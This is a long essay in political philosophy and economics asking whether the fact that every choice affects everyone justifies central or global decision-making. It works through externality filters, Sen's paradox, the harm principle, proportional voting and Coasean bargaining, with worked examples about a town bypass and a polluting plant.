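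Under these tests, the bypass's lorries and its carbon dioxide call for different responses. The lorries seriously affect the town and the village, and the county can step in if the two can't agree about them. The carbon dioxide affects everyone, and towns acting separately are unlikely to limit it enough, so there is a case for a global rule on emissions. But a global body can limit emissions without deciding where the road goes. A decision's spillover can therefore justify regulating that spillover centrally without justifying central control of the whole decision.

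Held's view relies on subsidiarity and on the word "significantly", so it offers little support for the numbered argument. Lagerspetz thinks even the most ardent cosmopolitans would leave most issues to regional, national or local bodies.

### When one person could harm everyone

The numbered argument would be stronger if ordinary choices could seriously harm everyone. Bostrom considers how this might happen in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial and some moderately harmful, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

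In his main example, Bostrom imagines that physics had allowed people to make a nuclear weapon from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Governments could try to ban the research or confiscate the materials, but the secret would get out, and he thinks it plausible that hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city. Some would act from hatred or delusion, and others just to see what happened.

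The argument holds even if such people are extremely rare. Suppose 100 million people could build the bomb and one in a million of them would use it. We should then expect 100 attacks, even though any particular person is almost certainly harmless.

Bostrom hypothesizes that at some level of technology the devastation of civilization becomes extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent crimes by individuals and small groups, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than 50% lasting over a decade. He treats the hypothesis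 as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

If Bostrom is right, what someone does in a kitchen could matter enormously to the herder in Mongolia, but that doesn't mean the herder needs a vote on it. He is especially concerned with acts that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. A world referendum on banning home-made nuclear bombs would be nearly unanimous but wouldn't stop the 100 attackers. The example supports central enforcement of a ban that nearly everyone already wants.

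This could still give the centre a great deal of power. Bostrom says that a general capacity to deal with inventions of this type would require real-time surveillance of the whole world. Even if the ban covered only one kind of device, the authorities would have to watch everyone, because they couldn't tell in advance who might make it in a kitchen. The centre could then use the same surveillance to enforce other rules. Bostrom also lists narrower measures that would give partial protection, such as background checks for staff in some biology laboratories, or limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers.

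A vote seems more useful in another of his scenarios, where a great many people each do slight damage that adds up to devastation. He imagines a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than ours. People would disagree about who should cut emissions and by how much, and those who would bear the burden have an obvious claim to be heard.

*Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. Its author has not seen data showing a rise in the damage small groups can do with guns, bombs, germs or hacking. The post also warns against basing policy on unlikely extreme cases. I don't think this lack of data refutes Bostrom, since a black ball could arrive without any earlier trend. But it is a reason not to treat the danger as established, and surveillance of everyone would be a heavy burden to impose for a mere possibility.

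### Changing who is born

The bypass also affects who is born, which further supports the premise that every choice affects everyone. Tännsjö quotes the best-known statement of this kind of effect, by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Suppose a community chooses between two economic policies, one of which gives a slightly higher standard of living over the next century. Over time, people would marry different partners under the two policies, or conceive children at different times. Parfit thought that after three centuries there might be nobody in the community who would have been born under both policies.

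Few effects are larger than determining who will exist, but it is hard to find anyone to whom this gives a claim to decide. Tännsjö sorts future people into three groups. Necessary people will exist whatever we choose. A few generations after any major political decision, there are hardly any of them, and those few probably live somewhere the decision barely touches. Actual people will exist because of what we choose. Like the woman born because of the bypass, they are no worse off for it if their lives are worth living. Merely possible people would have existed if we had chosen differently, but they never will, so there is nobody to complain.

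Tännsjö believes it is wrong to dispose of nuclear waste in a way that lowers the quality of life for people centuries from now. But he concludes that their interests don't explain why it is wrong, since they owe their existence to the policy that produced the waste. The explanation has to come from some other moral view, such as one that compares the total well-being in different possible futures. He allows exceptions for some private acts. If I hide a tin of poisoned food and someone eats it generations later, I have harmed that person.

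Even if Tännsjö is wrong about harm, future people can't vote. Some writers have proposed reserving seats in legislatures for people who would represent them. Tännsjö replies that future people could never hold those legislators to account, so the legislators wouldn't be their representatives in the ordinary political sense.

People alive now might claim a say because they care what kind of world their descendants inherit. But they face a problem that philosophers, including James Lenman and Hilary Greaves, call cluelessness. Building the bypass may lead to the birth of a tyrant in 300 years, but so may not building it, and nobody can tell which is more likely. A vote helps people protect their interests only if they have some idea which option serves them, so when the possibilities on each side look the same, they have no reason to vote either way.

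With nuclear waste, by contrast, we can predict that a leak would be bad for whoever lives near the site, even though we don't know who that will be. So people alive today have something definite to argue about, whether or not Tännsjö is right about how to explain the wrong. The bypass's effects on who meets whom give them nothing as definite. A superintelligence might remove our ignorance by tracing those effects, though tracing them over centuries may be impossible. If it did, cluelessness would no longer be a reason to leave such choices alone.

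### Sharing power without a world vote

Goodin's article also considers two alternatives in case a world electorate cannot be achieved, according to a blogger's page-by-page notes. One is to let each electorate decide only matters in which its members have direct interests, which would protect people's private lives and the internal running of businesses. The other is a globally agreed system of international law under which people could claim compensation for harm from decisions made elsewhere. Under either alternative, the council could still decide where its road goes.

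In *Global democracy* (2010), he argues that the Reform Acts, which widened the British franchise, came late in the process of becoming democratic. Critics dismiss global democracy as unrealistic because they picture one person, one vote across the world, on the model of those Acts. Earlier steps included limits on the sovereign's arbitrary rule and ways of holding the sovereign accountable. For the bypass, this suggests that the village might begin by asking for limits on night-time lorries and a council that has to answer its complaints, without any right to vote in the town.

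*Defining the demos* (2012) makes a more basic objection to giving votes to everyone with an interest. It recommends asking which actions are permissible instead of who should decide. If the noise in the village exceeds what any town may inflict on its neighbours, the road is wrong even if the villagers had votes and lost. This seems right about serious wrongs, but it helps less when several routes are permissible and the town and the village prefer different ones.

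Pogge (1992), in *Cosmopolitanism and sovereignty*, argues that concern for human rights should focus on global arrangements, because these have the greatest effect on living conditions worldwide. He proposes a "vertical dispersal of sovereignty" rather than a world state, spreading governmental authority over many nested territorial units. He expects this to improve the prospects for peace and to reduce severe poverty, oppression and ecological damage. His proposal takes global effects seriously without giving any one level all the power, but it needs a further rule for dividing the work between levels. Held's tests are one candidate.

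### Votes in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey defend the rule that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it. They define a stake as how much the choice between the options affects someone's interests, understood as human flourishing and not just money. Someone who feels strongly about an issue but has no stake in it gets no formal power.

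Brighouse and Fleurbaey think that giving people power in proportion to their stakes explains why a region can decide regional matters and a woman can decide what to believe and where to live. Equal power over everything would instead require all important elections to be worldwide. They say a centralized system might show everyone equal respect, "but at a low level", because each community has to obey outsiders on its own affairs. They still think proportionality calls for some kind of world government, since many issues now have worldwide consequences.

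They also prove a theorem in its favour. Let I_i(x) measure how well option x serves person i's interests. Let f be a function that gives extra weight to gains by people who are badly off. In a vote between x and y, give person i a voting weight of

|f(I_i(x)) − f(I_i(y))|.

If everyone votes for the option that better serves their own interests, x wins exactly when the sum of f(I_i(x)) over all people is greater than the sum of f(I_i(y)). This is because each person's vote is weighted by the size of their gain or loss, so adding up the votes on each side adds up the gains and losses. The better option by this standard therefore always wins, and the rule can't produce the cycles that can arise in ordinary majority voting, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

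Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that even if officials knew everyone's stakes this precisely, they would still need a vote to pick the best option. A stake measures only how much someone's interests depend on the choice, so a vote is needed to learn which option each person favors. Their argument works when rough estimates of the stakes are good enough.

Rough estimates of people's stakes may not be good enough when billions of tiny stakes can outweigh a town's, as in the earlier weighted vote on the bypass. Suppose this time that the town's 1,000 people each have a stake of 1 and all favour the road, while eight billion strangers each have a stake of one ten-millionth. The strangers' combined weight is 800, so the town wins even if all of them vote against the road. If each stranger's stake is one millionth, their combined weight is 8,000, and they can defeat the town if about 56% of them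 vote against the road. The two sides have equal weight when each stranger's stake is one eight-millionth.

The stakes can be expressed in money, though Brighouse and Fleurbaey wouldn't define them so narrowly. If the road is worth $10,000 to each resident, the smaller stake is a tenth of a cent per stranger and the larger is one cent. No survey could detect the difference, and a stranger would lose more than either amount by spending a minute on the questionnaire. Whoever estimates the stakes could therefore change who wins without changing anyone's vote, and no one could show that the estimate was wrong.

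I don't think the larger figure makes the rule absurd. If eight billion people lose a cent each, the total loss is $80 million, while the town gains only $10 million, so a utilitarian would side with the strangers. But nobody knows whether the loss is $80 million, $8 million or nothing.

A different weighting rule would avoid the need to measure stakes. Angell and Huseby discuss Goodin and Tanasoca's Equal Quantum Criterion, which gives everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they like. If each resident used 1% of her voting power on the bypass, the strangers could match the town by using about one part in 800 million of theirs, but few would bother. The weakness is that people can also use their voting power on decisions that don't affect them. Two thousand outsiders who hated the idea of the road and used 1% each would outvote the town two to one, even if they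 all lived more than 1,000 miles away from it.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey mainly want power to rise with stakes, and they don't claim that their rule is always easy to apply. They say that measuring a stake requires a general theory of justice to settle which interests matter and how much. If that theory ignored losses of a cent, the decision about the bypass would return to the town. Defenders of the theory would then have to explain why the same reasoning doesn't excuse each small contribution to a warmer climate.

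## Which effects should count

Brighouse and Fleurbaey rely on a theory of justice to decide which interests matter when people share power over a decision. Many economists and philosophers hope to settle this with less than a theory of justice. They would exclude whole classes of effects before anyone compares sizes or draws boundaries, and they expect so few effects to remain that most decisions would stay local. A rule that excludes a class of effects is called a filter here. Someone who accepts the right filters can agree that the bypass affects the herder in Mongolia in a dozen ways and still deny that any of these effects gives him a claim to share in the decision.

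Economists also need to limit which effects count in their own work. According to *The Problem of Externalities*, a chapter in a public finance textbook, an economy is so interdependent that almost any important activity affects third parties, which is close to the first premise of the numbered argument. The usual definition of an externality, as an effect on third parties, is therefore too imprecise for policy.

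### Effects that work through prices

When a new bakery opens, the old one may lose half its customers, which can greatly affect its owner. Economists call this a pecuniary effect, meaning an effect on others that works only through market prices. Even when such effects are large, economists usually leave them out when they ask whether a choice does more harm than good.

They do so because other people gain what the old baker loses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that competition cuts the price of a loaf from $2.00 to $1.90 and the old baker still sells 1,000 loaves a week. He loses $100 a week, and his customers save $100. He will probably bake fewer loaves at the lower price, but this hardly changes the result, because in a competitive market the last loaf he baked cost him about as much as he sold it for. Smoke from the new oven is different, because nobody receives what the neighbours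 lose.

In *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986) set out this standard argument before explaining where it fails. It works for small price changes in a competitive economy whose prices reflect true costs. The gains to buyers or sellers then cancel the losses to the other side, and people's adjustments to the new prices cause negligible loss because they were already doing the best they could at the old ones.

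A price change can also be a sign of some other effect. If houses near the bypass lose value because of the noise, the noise is a real harm and still counts when the fall in prices is left out. Counting both would count the same harm twice.

The gains and losses cancel in dollars, but losing $100 may matter more to a struggling baker than saving ten cents each matters to a thousand people. Greenwald and Stiglitz assume that the government can compensate losers with direct transfers, and note that if it can't, the calculation has to give different weights to different people's gains and losses. So a reader who cares about the baker's poverty has a reason to count his loss, even if the dollar total is zero.

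The dollars don't always cancel either. Greenwald and Stiglitz mention monopoly as one familiar reason, and it could easily apply to bakeries. Suppose a loaf sells for 50 cents more than it costs to bake, and a new shop takes 400 sales a week from the old one without any change in price. The new shop earns $200 a week on those loaves and spends $150 on rent and ovens, so its owner is $50 better off. The old baker is $200 worse off. If the customers are eating the same bread at the same price, the three groups are together $150 a week worse off.

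Greenwald and Stiglitz's own contribution concerns economies in which people lack information or can't insure against every risk, which they say describes practically all economies. Insurance is their clearest case. Suppose 10,000 identical households insure with a company that covers the whole cost of a fire. The company can't see who owns a fire extinguisher, so it charges everyone the same premium, equal to the average claim. An extinguisher costs $50 a year and reduces a household's expected claims by $80. A household that buys one lowers every premium by only 0.8 cents, which is all it gets back for its $50, so nobody buys one. If every household bought one, each premium would fall by $80 and each household would be $30 better off. The households affect one another only through the price of insurance, but their losses aren't offset by gains to anyone else.

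Greenwald and Stiglitz suggest subsidizing goods that make insured losses rarer or smaller, like fire extinguishers, and taxing goods that do the opposite, like alcohol. These taxes and subsidies would achieve nothing more if insurers could observe everything people buy that affects the risk and set premiums accordingly.

Missing markets cause a similar problem, as Lee and Zeckhauser (1982) had already argued in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*. A contingent claim is a contract that pays out if a particular event happens, such as a drought. Suppose nobody can buy one. Households that store grain lower its price in a dry year, which helps buyers and hurts sellers by the same number of dollars. But a dollar may be worth far more to a family whose crop has failed than to a seller with a full barn, and the two had no way to share the risk in advance.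 Each household ignores this effect when it decides how much to store, because its own stock hardly moves the price.

So the pecuniary filter is an approximation, and its accuracy depends on how well markets work. Even the bypass's effect on the price of bitumen might matter a little. Correcting such effects doesn't require a central planner, since a tax or subsidy leaves people to make their own choices. Greenwald and Stiglitz point out that observable figures, such as total insurance payouts, could in principle help show which taxes would work, but they say they ignore the politics of enacting them. They also say that what the government knows is of "central importance", but they set that question aside for most of their analysis. A finance ministry that can't tell who needs compensating may do better to leave price effects alone, but a superintelligence might know enough to correct many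 of them.

### Effects that nobody wants to change

A household plants trees, and its neighbour enjoys looking at them. Once the household has planted q dozen, another dozen is worth 10 − q to it and costs 2. It therefore plants until 10 − q = 2, which gives 8 dozen trees. Another dozen is worth 5 − q to the neighbour until there are 5 dozen, after which more trees make no difference to him.

The neighbour's total gain is the area of a triangle with base and height 5, which is 12.5. The household took no account of this large benefit, yet the neighbour wouldn't pay anything for a ninth dozen, and a planner who cared equally about both of them would also stop at 8. An effect is inframarginal when it matters to someone overall but they don't want a small change in the activity. Buchanan and Stubblebine's *Externality* (1962) distinguishes these effects from ones that give somebody a reason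 to want a change.

Suppose the neighbour likes trees more, so that another dozen is worth 9 − q to him. When the household stops at 8 dozen, he would pay up to 1 per dozen for some more. The best amount for the two together is 8.5 dozen, where (10 − q) + (9 − q) = 2. The extra half dozen is worth 0.375 to the neighbour and costs the household a net 0.125, so any payment between those amounts would leave both better off.

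At 8.5 dozen the neighbour would still like more trees, but planting them would cost the household more than they would be worth to him. Buchanan and Stubblebine call such an effect Pareto-irrelevant, because changing it could not make one of the two better off without making the other worse off. So an outside effect can remain, and the person affected can still want a change, even when nothing has gone wrong. Arranging the payment also costs money, and if the two of them would have to spend more than 0.25 on meetings and lawyers, the household might as well stop at 8.

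Haddock (2003), in *Irrelevant Internalities, Irrelevant Externalities, and Irrelevant Anxieties*, applies this to an argument much like the one about the bypass. One could argue that the United States should look after Oregon's forests instead of Oregon, because nearly every Dakotan values them a little. By the same reasoning, the United Nations should take over, because some people in Quebec, Paraguay, Finland and Kenya value them too.

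Haddock replies that "externalities are everywhere but usually economically meaningless." He argues that nearly all these people want less forest than Oregon would keep anyway. People who love forests are more likely to move to Oregon, and once the state has enough trees for its keenest residents, the Dakotans have all they want, because one person's enjoyment of the trees takes nothing from another's. The state government therefore represents most of the people who would want a change. Haddock thinks even the state often needn't act, because a few enthusiasts will pay for what they want and everybody else will benefit.

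This is probably the best economic reply to the numbered argument, since it lets us accept that everyone is affected while denying that everyone has a reason to interfere. It depends on a few people wanting much more of the good than the rest do. That seems plausible for forests and gardens, but it fails for the bypass's carbon dioxide, because nobody has had so much relief from a warming climate that they wouldn't care about a little more. Haddock himself says his model doesn't fit cases where nobody enforces property rights, as with much rainforest destruction.

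The filter also applies only to small changes, and some choices are all or nothing. The household gains 32 from its trees after paying for them, so if a developer offers 40 to clear the plot, the household will accept and be 8 better off. But the first neighbour, who wants no more than 5 dozen trees, will lose 12.5. Together they lose 44.5 and gain only 40. The neighbour's benefit looked irrelevant when the only question was whether to plant a few more trees, but it makes clearing the plot a net loss. Harms can work the same way. An angler whose river has no fish left gains nothing from slightly cleaner water, although he would gain a great deal from a clean river.

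A more capable centre would also make part of this filter redundant. Suppose two people miss out on the gain from 8.5 dozen trees only because lawyers are expensive. If a machine could find out what both of them wanted and arrange the payment for almost nothing, there would be a reason to use it. There would be no reason to if the neighbour already had all the trees he wanted.

### Preferences about other people's lives

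Some people would pay to change a choice that doesn't affect their money, sleep or view, because they dislike how someone else lives. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, mentions a majority who want your walls white when you want them pink, and another "nosey enough" to insist that you sleep on your back. If welfare means getting what one wants, these majorities are worse off when you ignore them. A neighbour who dislikes pink strongly enough could then have a larger stake in your walls than you do.

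Sen shows that such preferences can cause trouble even when nobody has a majority. His example involves one copy of a racy novel and two people, a prude and a lewd reader. Either the prude reads it, the lewd reader reads it, or nobody does. The prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd reader enjoy it. The lewd reader most wants the prude to have to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

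| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reader reads it |
| Lewd reader | Prude reads it | Lewd reader reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose society lets the lewd reader and the prude each decide whether to read the book, if the alternative is that nobody does. The lewd reader wants to read it, so his reading it ranks above nobody reading it. The prude doesn't want to, so nobody reading it ranks above the prude reading it. But both prefer the prude reading it to the lewd reader reading it. If society also follows any preference that everyone shares, then the prude reading it ranks above the lewd reader reading it, and the ranking is circular. Whichever outcome society picks, another ranks higher under one of its own principles.

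Sen's general theorem proves that no rule for collective decisions can meet all three of these conditions: it works whatever people prefer, it follows the Pareto principle (if everyone prefers one outcome to another, so does society), and it lets each of at least two people settle one choice between two outcomes. Unanimity can therefore conflict with even a very small amount of individual liberty, although it seems the safest basis for a collective decision.

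Hillinger and Lapham objected that Sen had misdescribed liberalism. They thought there is no general presumption in favour of leaving a person free once her choices "impinge on the welfare of others". Sen (1971) answered that liberalism would then defend a person's freedom only as long as nobody objected to what she did. It would not address privacy or the rights of minorities. It would also add nothing to the Pareto principle, which already supports letting someone do what she wants when nobody minds. Sen called this version of liberalism an "empty box". His reply applies equally to anyone who accepts the second premise of the numbered argument and counts every loss of welfare, including the prude's.

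One way out is to ignore nosy preferences and count only what each person wants for himself. The prude then ranks reading the book himself last, and the lewd reader ranks reading it himself first. Both would now rather have the lewd reader read it than the prude, so the circle disappears and the lewd reader gets the book.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued against counting external preferences, which concern other people's enjoyment of goods and opportunities, alongside personal preferences, which concern one's own. Suppose that 45 people want the town to build a swimming pool and 55 want a theatre. Another 20 would use neither but admire athletes, so they vote for the pool, which wins by 65 to 55. Dworkin thought that counting those 20 votes treats the swimmers' wishes as more important than the theatregoers' merely because other people think well of swimmers.

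The economist John Harsanyi, a utilitarian, wanted to exclude a narrower set of preferences: antisocial ones, such as those that come from sadism or envy. He reasoned that a utilitarian cares about people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help him hurt another.

Dworkin's proposal excludes the prude's wish to keep the book from the lewd reader, because it concerns somebody else's reading. Harsanyi's may not, since a prude who sincerely believes that the book will corrupt its reader is acting from a kind of goodwill. Dworkin's test also excludes many preferences that people admire. A woman who wants the children next door to be safe from their father has a preference about other people's lives, and so does someone who wants foreign factories to stop employing eight-year-olds. Most people think that these preferences deserve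 attention and that the preference about pink walls doesn't. But to explain the difference, they have to say that a child's safety is everybody's business and wall paint isn't, and the test was supposed to determine what counts as everybody's business.

Letting each person describe the choice in his own terms doesn't help much to resolve Sen's paradox. For example, the prude may see a man corrupting himself where the lewd reader sees a man reading a novel. Mapping Ignorance, a science blog, reports that the philosopher Hun Chung proved a version of Sen's theorem for people who conceive of the same events differently, which disappointed those who hoped such differences would dissolve the paradox.

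Another escape is to assume that people won't have nosy preferences, since a tolerant society may never face the prude's problem. But *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* suggests that this escape isn't easily available to followers of the philosopher Philip Pettit, whose republican account treats freedom as security against other people's arbitrary power. That makes sense, because someone who is free only while the neighbours happen to be tolerant isn't secure.

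### Wrongs instead of effects

None of the filters so far rules out a vote for the three rejected men in Nozick's example of the woman with four suitors. They lose something that matters enormously to them, and their loss isn't a price effect offset by somebody else's gain. They want a different decision, and their preferences aren't merely nosy, since each man wants something for his own life. Anyone who thinks they have no claim to a vote therefore needs another reason, and the obvious one is that the woman wrongs nobody by refusing.

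Mill's reply to the objection that nobody is isolated supports the same conclusion, because he lets society step in when conduct breaches a specific duty or does definite damage. In 1960 the political theorist John Rees put this idea at the centre of his reading of *On Liberty*. Critics had long called Mill's principle useless because practically everything we do affects others. Rees pointed out that many passages concern conduct that injures other people's interests, which is a much smaller class. On his account, a person's interests depend on what society recognizes as her legitimate expectations of others. People with unusually delicate feelings may therefore suffer badly from a neighbour's habits without any injury to their interests.

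Rees's test seems to sort the bypass's effects sensibly. Most people think that villagers are entitled to sleep at night, and hardly anybody thinks that builders are entitled to buy bitumen at last year's price. But the test depends on whatever standards a society happens to have. If everyone in a town believed that respectable people are entitled not to live near an unmarried couple, the couple's neighbours would have a recognized interest in driving them out. To protect the couple, a follower of Rees would have to say that the town recognizes the wrong interests, which requires a standard other than recognition.

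Nozick avoids this problem by appealing to rights that don't depend on local opinion, but this helps only readers who accept his list of rights. The criminal law theorist Tadros (2011) considers a related proposal that the state may punish conduct only if it wrongfully interferes with other people's sovereignty, meaning roughly their authority over their own lives. He concludes that neither this principle nor the principle that the state shouldn't punish harmless conduct is valid as it stands, though he grants that each contains part of the truth.

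A filter that counts only wrongs can also be too strict if people use it to decide which effects deserve attention as well as who should vote. If the town chooses a permissible route that ruins a café on the old road, it may have wronged nobody, but a decent council would consider the café before choosing. As Nozick allows, an effect can be a reason for the decision-maker to weigh without being a ground for sharing power.

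### When every side claims harm

In November 1998, fourteen Chicago neighbourhoods voted to close their liquor stores, bars and lounges. Harcourt (1999), in *The Collapse of the Harm Principle*, reports that more than 15% of the city had by then voted itself dry, under a law from the end of Prohibition. Mayor Richard Daley said that residents were voting for their home values and their children, and that this was a "quality of life issue", whereas an earlier temperance movement might have said that drinking was sinful.

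Harcourt finds the same change across American arguments about vice. Mayor Rudolph Giuliani of New York defended a crackdown on graffiti, begging and public drinking by claiming that minor disorder leads to serious crime. The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon proposed restricting pornography because she believed it injured women, and left its morality aside. Officials in New York and San Francisco moved to close gay bathhouses in the 1980s, arguing that the bathhouses spread AIDS.

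By the 1990s, opponents of the marijuana laws were also talking about harm. Thirty years earlier, they had called smoking marijuana a victimless crime. Now they emphasized the damage done by the war on drugs and described their own proposals as "harm reduction".

Mill and his twentieth-century followers H. L. A. Hart and Joel Feinberg treated harm to others as a necessary but not sufficient condition for legal punishment. If a practice harmed nobody else, they believed the state should leave it alone, whatever the majority thought of it. Harcourt argues that this condition no longer excludes anything in practice, because people now make serious claims of harm about nearly every practice that anyone wants to ban. They then argue about which harms are worse, but the harm principle includes no method for comparing them. Feinberg set aside minor harms and considered how likely a harm was, but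 he thought legislators had to rely on their own fallible judgement when two serious harms conflicted.

The tavern owners in Chicago could have claimed harm as well, since the vote put them out of business. Ronald Coase pointed out that, in general, preventing harm to one party harms the other. If harm to the residents counts under the harm principle, harm to the owners has to count too.

Harcourt's title may claim too much. A mayor who says that graffiti leads to murder is making a causal claim that may be false. Mill's followers could keep their principle by demanding good evidence before they count a harm. Harcourt is studying the arguments people make in public, and he says explicitly that he isn't claiming that these arguments explain what legislators and judges do. His examples show that appeals to harm have become very common, but not that most of the alleged harms are real or large.

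Demanding evidence of harm helps less if the first premise of the numbered argument is true, because almost every practice would harm somebody slightly and a good enough investigation would prove it. If a superintelligence could show that one more bar in a neighbourhood leads on average to one extra assault every ten years, the residents would have the evidence that Mill's followers demanded. People objecting to a late-night restaurant or a football ground might have it too. The harm principle would then need to set a minimum size of harm, which brings back the problem that tiny stakes can add up.

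### Can a filter be neutral?

A neutral filter, one that people could accept whatever their moral views, would let them agree on who should decide about the bars without first agreeing on whether the bars were bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* discusses several attempts to find principled limits on what law may do, including the idea that law must in some sense be neutral, and suggests that such limits are hard to find.

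The pecuniary filter depends on the assumption that the old baker has no right to his customers. A medieval baker whose guild had the exclusive right to sell bread in town would have seen the newcomer as a thief, and the customers' savings as part of what was stolen. Economists can correctly reply that such monopolies raise the price of bread, but whether cheaper bread matters more than a craftsman's security is a moral question.

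The inframarginal filter comes closest to being neutral. If a neighbour is content with the number of trees, hardly any moral view gives him a complaint about it. Neutrality is harder when people do want a change, because whether it is worth making can depend on who has the right to begin with. Suppose a villager can afford to pay only $200 a year for quiet nights, but would want at least $2,000 a year to give them up if they were his by right. Driving at night is worth $1,000 a year to the hauliers. If the hauliers start with the right to drive at night, the villager can't pay them enough to stop, so the noise isn't worth correcting. If he starts with a right to quiet, they can't pay him enough to give it up, so the same noise is worth correcting.

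Filters for nosy preferences and for wrongs are less neutral, since applying either one requires a view about whose business something is. Smith (2004) argues in *The Hollowness of the Harm Principle* that the principle lets advocates hide such views and win arguments "without earning their way", and that public debate would be better if they stopped using it. This is a fair complaint against anyone who presents a disputed moral judgement as a mere finding of harm. It is less damaging to someone like Nozick, who openly relies on a theory of rights.

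A filter can also be useful without being neutral if people with different moral views happen to agree on what it excludes. For example, they can agree that a woman's suitors should get no vote on whom she marries. A utilitarian may leave the choice to her because she will live with the result, a libertarian because her life is her own, and a Catholic because the Church holds that a marriage without free consent is invalid. There is probably similar agreement about pink walls and the price of bitumen, at least in liberal societies. There is much less about pornography or neighbourhood bars, so applying a filter to those cases means taking a side in a moral dispute.

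Defenders of the numbered argument could say that the choice of filter affects everyone and so belongs to everyone. If that means a world vote, a majority could adopt a filter that counts the effects on the suitors again. Anyone who thinks the woman's right doesn't depend on what other people want will deny that such a vote could take it away.

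## Bargains, prices and compensation instead of central decision

Some effects meet every test for whether they count and still don't call for a new decision-maker. The lorries on the bypass wake people in the village, and hardly anyone would deny that this counts. But the village might be content with double glazing, a ban on lorries after ten at night or $50,000 a year, and the council could agree to any of these while keeping control of the road. People who take this position accept that spillovers are real and often large, but deny that dealing with one requires a body that decides for both places.

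In the 1950s, most economists thought that a factory whose smoke harmed its neighbours should compensate them, pay a tax equal to the damage, or move elsewhere. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that these remedies often have bad results, because they ignore the harm that stopping the smoke does to the factory. He thought the real question was which of the two should be allowed to harm the other.

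His main example is a cattle-raiser whose steers stray into a farmer's crops. A third steer would destroy another $3 of crops a year. If the cattle-raiser is liable for the damage, keeping the third steer costs him $3 in compensation. If he isn't liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to do without it, so he gives up $3 by keeping it. Either way he keeps the steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him after his other costs. The law has to define who holds the right, since otherwise neither man knows who must pay whom. But as long as bargaining costs nothing, the size of the herd doesn't depend on who holds it.

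### An upstream plant and a downstream town

Suppose a plant gains 100 a year by discharging waste into a river, and this costs a town downstream 60 a year. The table shows what happens if they can bargain freely, compared with a year with no discharge.

| Who starts with the right | What they agree | Plant | Town | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plant may discharge | Nothing: the town would pay at most 60 to stop it, and the plant would want at least 100 | 100 | −60 | 40 |
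| The town may forbid it | The plant pays between 60 and 100 for permission, say 80 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The plant discharges in both cases, and the total is the same. But the town is 80 better off, and the plant 80 worse off, if the town starts with the right. If the plant gained only 40 from discharging, it would stop in both cases, either because the town paid it to or because it couldn't afford the town's permission.

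Economists call this result the Coase theorem. In the modern version given by Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011) in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, voluntary bargaining leads to an efficient outcome if rights are well defined and perfectly enforced, everyone has complete information, and negotiating costs nothing. They add that nobody has proved the theorem in full generality. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, describes it as one of the most influential and controversial ideas in post-war economics, and part of the controversy is over what the theorem states. The claim that the outcome is the same whoever starts with the right is less secure than the claim that the outcome is efficient. It failed in the earlier example of the villager who could pay only $200 for quiet nights but would have wanted $2,000 to give them up.

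When its conditions hold, the theorem is a strong reply to the numbered argument. The plant's choice badly affects the town, yet no higher body has to decide how much waste goes into the river.

### Four remedies

A negotiated payment is one of four common remedies for a spillover. The second is a Pigouvian charge, named after the economist A. C. Pigou, which makes whoever causes a harm pay the government an amount equal to it. The third is liability, where a court orders whoever caused the harm to compensate the people harmed after they have suffered losses. The fourth is central command, where the government tells whoever causes the harm what to do.

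With a charge of 60, the plant discharges only if it gains more than 60. To set the charge, the government needs to know only what the waste costs the town. To issue the right command, it would also have to know what discharging is worth to the plant. Liability leads the plant to the same decision, but the money goes to the town.

Coase's point that harm runs in both directions matters when the victim can also reduce the harm. Suppose the town could avoid the whole loss by digging a well for 20. The next table gives the total gain under each remedy, for a plant that gains 100 from discharging and for one that gains 50. In the last three rows, the plant and the town make no private deal.

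| Remedy | What the plant and the town still decide | Plant gains 100 | Plant gains 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated payment | Whether to discharge, whether to dig, and who pays | 80 | 30 |
| Charge of 60 | Whether to discharge and whether to dig | 80 | 0 |
| Liability | Whether to discharge (the town has no reason to dig) | 40 | 0 |
| Order to stop | Nothing that matters | 0 | 0 |

Under the charge, the town receives none of the money, so it digs the well to protect itself. But the charge of 60 still drives out the plant that gains 50, even though the well would have solved the problem for 20. A charge of 20 would have worked for both plants, but the government could set it only if it knew about the well. Under liability, the town expects full compensation and doesn't dig. Courts can reduce this problem by refusing to compensate people for losses they could cheaply have avoided. Coase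 describes a farmer in the town's position, who keeps planting a strip that cattle will trample, because the cattle-raiser has to pay for the crop. If the two can talk, the cattle-raiser will pay him to leave the strip bare.

Ordering the plant to stop discharging gives the worst result here because it is the wrong order. A fully informed government, like the centre in the discussion of Oates's theorem, could match the negotiated result by ordering the town to dig and letting the plant discharge.

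Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, argue that the usual versions of charges and bargains fail under uncertainty, since charges require precise knowledge of the harm and bargains require frictionless negotiation. They propose payments that depend on how far each person's or firm's action departs from the market average, and on a result that everyone can observe later. In their model, these payments achieve an efficient outcome without requiring anyone to disclose private information.

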